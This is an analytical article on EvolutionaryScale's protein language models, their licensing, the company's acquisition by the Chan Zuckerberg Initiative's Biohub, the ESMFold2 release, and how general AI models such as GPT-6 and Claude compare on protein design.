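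These arguments support open release in general, so they don't explain why the company released only the smallest ESM3. The largest has 70 times as many parameters and did much better in the company's own design tests. Academics got free access to Forge, which partly made up for this, and many of them couldn't have afforded the hardware to run a 98-billion-parameter model anyway. But they couldn't inspect or modify a model on Forge, and the company could withdraw it at any time.

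Safety might justify holding back the larger models, because nobody can recall weights once others have downloaded them. As a precaution, the company removed data on viruses and some other dangerous organisms from the open ESM3's training set, and Rives told Tech Brew that outside experts had reviewed the model. However, the need for revenue better explains most of the licence restrictions. Banning users from discovering drugs or training a rival model does little to stop someone from making a weapon, but it protects a business that hopes to sell drug design tools.

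The company needed revenue because larger models would cost far more than ESM3 and it had no other business to support them. How much it earned is unknown. The launch statement, the news coverage of the launch and the company's web pages name no paying customer and no deal with a drug company. The nine large drug companies mentioned in the launch statement were Amazon's customers and may not have been EvolutionaryScale's. Drug companies often keep such contracts private, so EvolutionaryScale may have had customers it couldn't name. Still, a start-up trying to win over a sceptical industry had good reason to announce a large partnership if it had one.

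## What happened to the company and its business plan?

The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative (CZI), the philanthropic organisation of Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan, bought EvolutionaryScale on 6 November 2025 for an undisclosed sum, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg and Chan bet AI can cure all disease*. The company had announced its seed round a little over 16 months earlier. Its 50 employees joined Biohub, the non-profit that now does all of CZI's scientific work, and Rives became head of science.

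Zuckerberg, who was running Meta when it disbanded the protein group in 2023, was now funding the group's leaders again, this time through his philanthropy. Joelle Pineau, who had defended Meta's commitment to exploratory research when the news came out, had since left Meta and was a guest at the event where the couple presented their plans.

### What kind of deal was it?

Accounts of the deal differ. Biohub (2025) announced only that the team "will join Biohub", while Axios reported that CZI had "purchased the operation". EvolutionaryScale's law firm, Gunderson Dettmer, calls it a "strategic transaction" in *Gunderson Client EvolutionaryScale Team Joins Biohub in Strategic Transaction*. According to a New York Times headline reposted in Ben's Bites' *The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative restructures to focus on AI and science*, CZI acquired the start-up's "team". Lux Capital lists the company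 as "Acquired: 2025".

The wording matters because technology companies sometimes hire a start-up's staff and license its technology without buying the company. But Biohub later relicensed models that EvolutionaryScale had owned. Hiring the staff alone wouldn't have allowed this, so CZI or Biohub must have obtained either the models or unusually broad rights to them.

CZI could have done this by buying the company's shares or by buying its assets, such as its models and code. A share purchase would also have given CZI the company's debts and customer contracts, whereas after an asset purchase the old corporation may still exist as a legal entity. The law firm's team included specialists in mergers, licensing, tax and executive pay, which would fit either arrangement.

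None of these accounts includes a price, so it is unclear whether the investors made money. Venture investors usually hold preferred shares, which entitle them to their original investment before founders and employees receive anything. If EvolutionaryScale's investors had the usual terms and put in $142 million, they would have lost money in a sale for less than that, and the founders would have received nothing for their shares. A sale at $1.0 billion, the valuation listed in one database, would have roughly repaid anyone who invested at that valuation, and anyone who invested at the 2023 valuation of $200 million could have made several times their money.

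By the time of the sale, two of the lead investors worked for Zuckerberg at Meta. Gurman and Wagner (2025) reported in late June that Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross would join Meta's new superintelligence group. Gross had left his previous job by 3 July, according to SiliconANGLE's *Safe Superintelligence CEO Daniel Gross joins Meta’s new AI lab* (2025). The Decoder reported that Friedman would work on applied research and products.

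Meta also reportedly arranged to buy 49% of the pair's venture fund, NFDG, according to ETCentric's *Meta Bows Superintelligence Labs, Continues AI Recruitment*. Meta may have had an indirect financial interest in the sale to CZI if that purchase went through and the fund held the EvolutionaryScale shares, but it is unclear whether either is true. None of these reports connects the investors' move to Meta with CZI's purchase four months later.

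### From selling access to giving models away

EvolutionaryScale needed to earn a return for its investors. Biohub is a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, so it can charge for services but has no shareholders to pay. Its money comes from Zuckerberg and Chan, who have committed more than $7 billion to charity since 2015 and pledged to give away 99% of their Meta shares, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL.

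Biohub said it would expand its computing capacity tenfold, to 10,000 GPUs by 2028, which implies that it had only about 1,000 when the team arrived. Friedman and Gross's Andromeda cluster, which EvolutionaryScale had shared with other start-ups, had at least 4,000 in early 2024.

The promise was still large, since renting 10,000 GPUs for a year at $2 to $3 an hour would cost $175 million to $263 million, about as much as the $200 million the founders' pitch had set aside for computing in its third year. At the training speed assumed earlier for ESM3, a cluster that size could repeat the model's final run in about three days. The team has to share the machines with Biohub's other projects, including models of whole cells and the immune system, but it no longer has to find customers or investors to pay for the computing.

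The licences also changed. The EvolutionaryScale page introducing ESMC now offers all three sizes as free downloads under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, modify and sell software as long as they keep the copyright notice. Companies no longer have to label their drugs "Generated with ESM" or pay for access to the 6-billion-parameter model. Biohub revised the page on 2 September 2026 "with updated licensing information", so the licences had changed by then. They may have changed on 27 May, when Biohub released new models and described the whole family as open and freely available.

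The revised page mentions ESM3 but doesn't offer it under the MIT licence. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic left ESM3 out of a project published in August 2026 because of its licence, so it had probably not moved to the MIT licence by that summer. Biohub may have changed the terms since.

For people who don't want to run ESMC themselves, the page links to a hosted service called Biohub Platform, which does what Forge used to do. Rives told Reuters researchers would get credits to pay for computing there. He also said outside platforms would carry the new models, and Reuters named Amazon's AWS Bio Discovery as one of them. Amazon can therefore still earn money from the models by renting out computers, as it had hoped to when it invested.

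It is unclear whether Forge still offers ESM3 or whether the paid listings on Amazon SageMaker continue. A company would have little reason to pay a licence fee for the largest ESMC model, which it can download for free, but it might still pay Amazon for the convenience of running it there.

### The release of May 2026

The team's first big release under the new arrangement came on 27 May 2026. Biohub (2026) described it as "a world model of protein biology" and released ESMC, a new ESM Atlas, and a new structure prediction program called ESMFold2.

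Callaway and Naddaf (2026), in *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts*, report that ESMFold2 is based on ESMC, the language model that Rives's team unveiled in 2024, when it was still a company. Investors had therefore funded the model underlying what the charity later gave away.

ESMFold2 predicts three-dimensional structures from ESMC's internal states, as the first ESMFold did with ESM2. It can also predict how several molecules fit together, which matters for drug design because most protein drugs work by attaching to another protein. Biohub reported that ESMFold2 beat AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's latest version, at predicting how antibodies attach to their targets, even without searching databases for evolutionary relatives. The atlas contains 6.8 billion protein sequences and 1.1 billion predicted structures, compared with just over 200 million structures in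 DeepMind's AlphaFold database.

Biohub also tested ESMFold2 in the laboratory by designing binders, proteins made to attach to a chosen target. It chose five targets from cancer and immunology:

- EGFR and PDGFRβ, which are involved in tumour growth
- PD-L1 and CTLA-4, which cancer cells exploit to hide from the immune system
- CD45, which regulates signalling in immune cells

Between 36% and 88% of the small designs attached to their targets. The rate was 15% to 29% for designs based on antibodies, which are harder to get right but closer to existing drugs. In laboratory tests, the PD-L1 binders also restored signalling in immune cells by blocking the same pathway as some approved cancer drugs.

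These laboratory results are much stronger than what EvolutionaryScale had at its launch, when its main result was a single fluorescent protein. But they are Biohub's own results, and a protein that attaches to its target in a dish is still years from being a drug.

Outside scientists mostly liked the release. Gemma Atkinson, a computational biologist at Lund University, told Callaway and Naddaf that the atlas should be "an extraordinary resource for biology". Christine Orengo of University College London said that scientists would first need to evaluate the predictions. Sergey Ovchinnikov of MIT was impressed by ESMFold2 but not very surprised. Isomorphic Labs had shown large gains with a proprietary model earlier in the year, and some open models that Biohub hadn't compared directly with ESMFold2 were also doing well.

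### Why did the company sell?

The announcements don't explain why EvolutionaryScale chose a sale over another round of investment. There are at least four plausible reasons, some better supported than others.

The cost of computing is the best-supported explanation. The founders had asked for $477 million over three years and announced raising less than a third of that. Their next models after ESM3 were also smaller. According to the older EvolutionaryScale page, training the largest ESMC took 2.37 × 10²³ FLOP, about 22% of what ESM3 took. At the rental prices used above, the final run would have cost less than $500,000. This was in December 2024, nearly halfway through a plan to spend most of the money on ever larger training runs. The company seems to have been unable to afford its original plan, but ESMC had a different purpose from ESM3, and the company may have trained larger models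 that it never released.

Slow revenue from drug companies is plausible but harder to show. EvolutionaryScale named no paying customer at its launch, and the founders had warned investors that useful therapies might take a decade. Without accounts or a customer list, outsiders can't tell whether sales fell short of the company's expectations or whether it never expected them to matter by 2025. Biohub's decision to give ESMC away doesn't settle the question, since a charity might also give away a profitable product.

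EvolutionaryScale had free rivals before the sale. RFdiffusion, a protein design program from the University of Washington, had been free since 2023, so anyone hoping to charge for similar software had to offer something better. The competition has grown since the sale. Stiffler's *UW protein institute led by Nobel winner unveils its first AI model* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the university's Institute for Protein Design released its first model developed jointly with NVIDIA, which had invested in EvolutionaryScale. UW Medicine's *Researchers achieve major advance in protein design* (2026) describes the model as open-source. It came too late to explain the sale, and there is no direct evidence that the earlier free programs caused it.

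The parties say Biohub was a better place to pursue the same mission. Biohub's *Launching the first large-scale scientific initiative combining frontier AI with frontier biology* argues that understanding cells and disease "cannot be solved by computation alone" and also requires new laboratory technology and data. Biohub had microscopes, laboratories and large collections of single-cell data, while EvolutionaryScale had planned to spend mainly on computing. This explanation fits Rives's long-standing wish to model biology as a whole, but the parties would probably have emphasised it whatever state the company's finances were in.

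The first and last explanations fit together well. EvolutionaryScale wanted to build much larger models, and its announced funding was too small for that. CZI was willing to pay for the computing and had the laboratories. It is unknown whether investors had refused to put in more money or the founders never asked.

### General AI models and the bet on specialised ones

EvolutionaryScale's investors had bet on large models built specially for biology. By late 2026, general-purpose AI models could do some of the same work.

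In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported laboratory tests of proteins designed with those models. GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small binders for five targets by reasoning and writing code. Specialised models then supplied the amino acid sequences and chose which designs to test. 凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, said that 35 of 322 designs (10.9%) attached to their targets. The original paper on RFdiffusion had reported 19%. GPT-6 did better at redesigning the parts of existing antibodies that touch the target, which is easier because the starting antibody already works. Of the redesigned fragments of five therapeutic antibodies, 66% still attached.

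*Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale* (Tu, 2026) challenged protein language models more directly, on the task they train on, predicting missing amino acids. Tu gave models the beginnings of 668 little-studied microbial proteins and asked for the next amino acid, then repeated the test with each protein's letters shuffled to control for guessing common amino acids. Claude Fable 5.2 was right 54% of the time on the real proteins and 9% on the shuffled ones, a gap of about 45 percentage points. The gap was 13 points for the 600-million-parameter ESMC and 8.5 for the small open ESM3.

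The test is unfair to the ESM models, which normally use the amino acids on both sides of a blank. When Tu gave ESM2 both sides, its gap rose from 7 points to about 35. Claude's gap was still larger, even though Claude had only one side. However, Tu did not include the 6-billion-parameter ESMC or the larger versions of ESM3 in the comparison.

Tu concludes that Anthropic trained its latest models on large numbers of protein sequences. If so, the founders were right that a language model can learn a lot from such sequences, but a company doesn't need a separate protein model to do it.

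General models now also use specialised ones as tools. *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) describes the Anthropic project that left out ESM3. Two Claude models worked from a 16,000-word guide to designing binders, for a day or two at a time, without human help on design decisions. They installed free design programs, generated candidates and ranked them. Two outside laboratories then made and tested the proteins. Of the 1,320 designs for the 15 targets with usable measurements, 354 (27%) attached to their targets. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) gives 10% to 15% as a typical rate.

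ESMFold2 was used to help choose which designs to test. Wilke (2026), in *Anthropic has not solved the peptide-binder design problem*, argues that ESMFold2 was the main reason for Claude's success, and that an expert using the tools directly could get similar binders for less than $200, rather than $20,000 with Claude. Wilke draws on a video by Brandon Frenz, an experienced protein designer who is building a platform for such tools and so has something to gain from the comparison.

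Shanehsazzadeh's figures support a more modest version of Wilke's claim. Before the project, Anthropic measured how well different programs could pick out the 391 working binders among 3,532 designs that other researchers had already tested. On a scale where 1 is perfect, AlphaFold 3, the older standard, scored 0.55 and ESMFold2 scored 0.61. Combining two versions of ESMFold2 with another open program, Protenix v2, raised the score to 0.66. ESMFold2's improvement over AlphaFold 3 is too small to explain the whole result. Anthropic didn't run the project without ESMFold2 to see how much worse Claude would do.

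The project also shows how licences affect which models people use. Under EvolutionaryScale's plan, a company like Anthropic would have paid to use ESM3. Anthropic instead chose ESMFold2 and ESMC, which had fewer restrictions. It could use them freely, and Biohub had no claim to a fee or to a share of any resulting drug.
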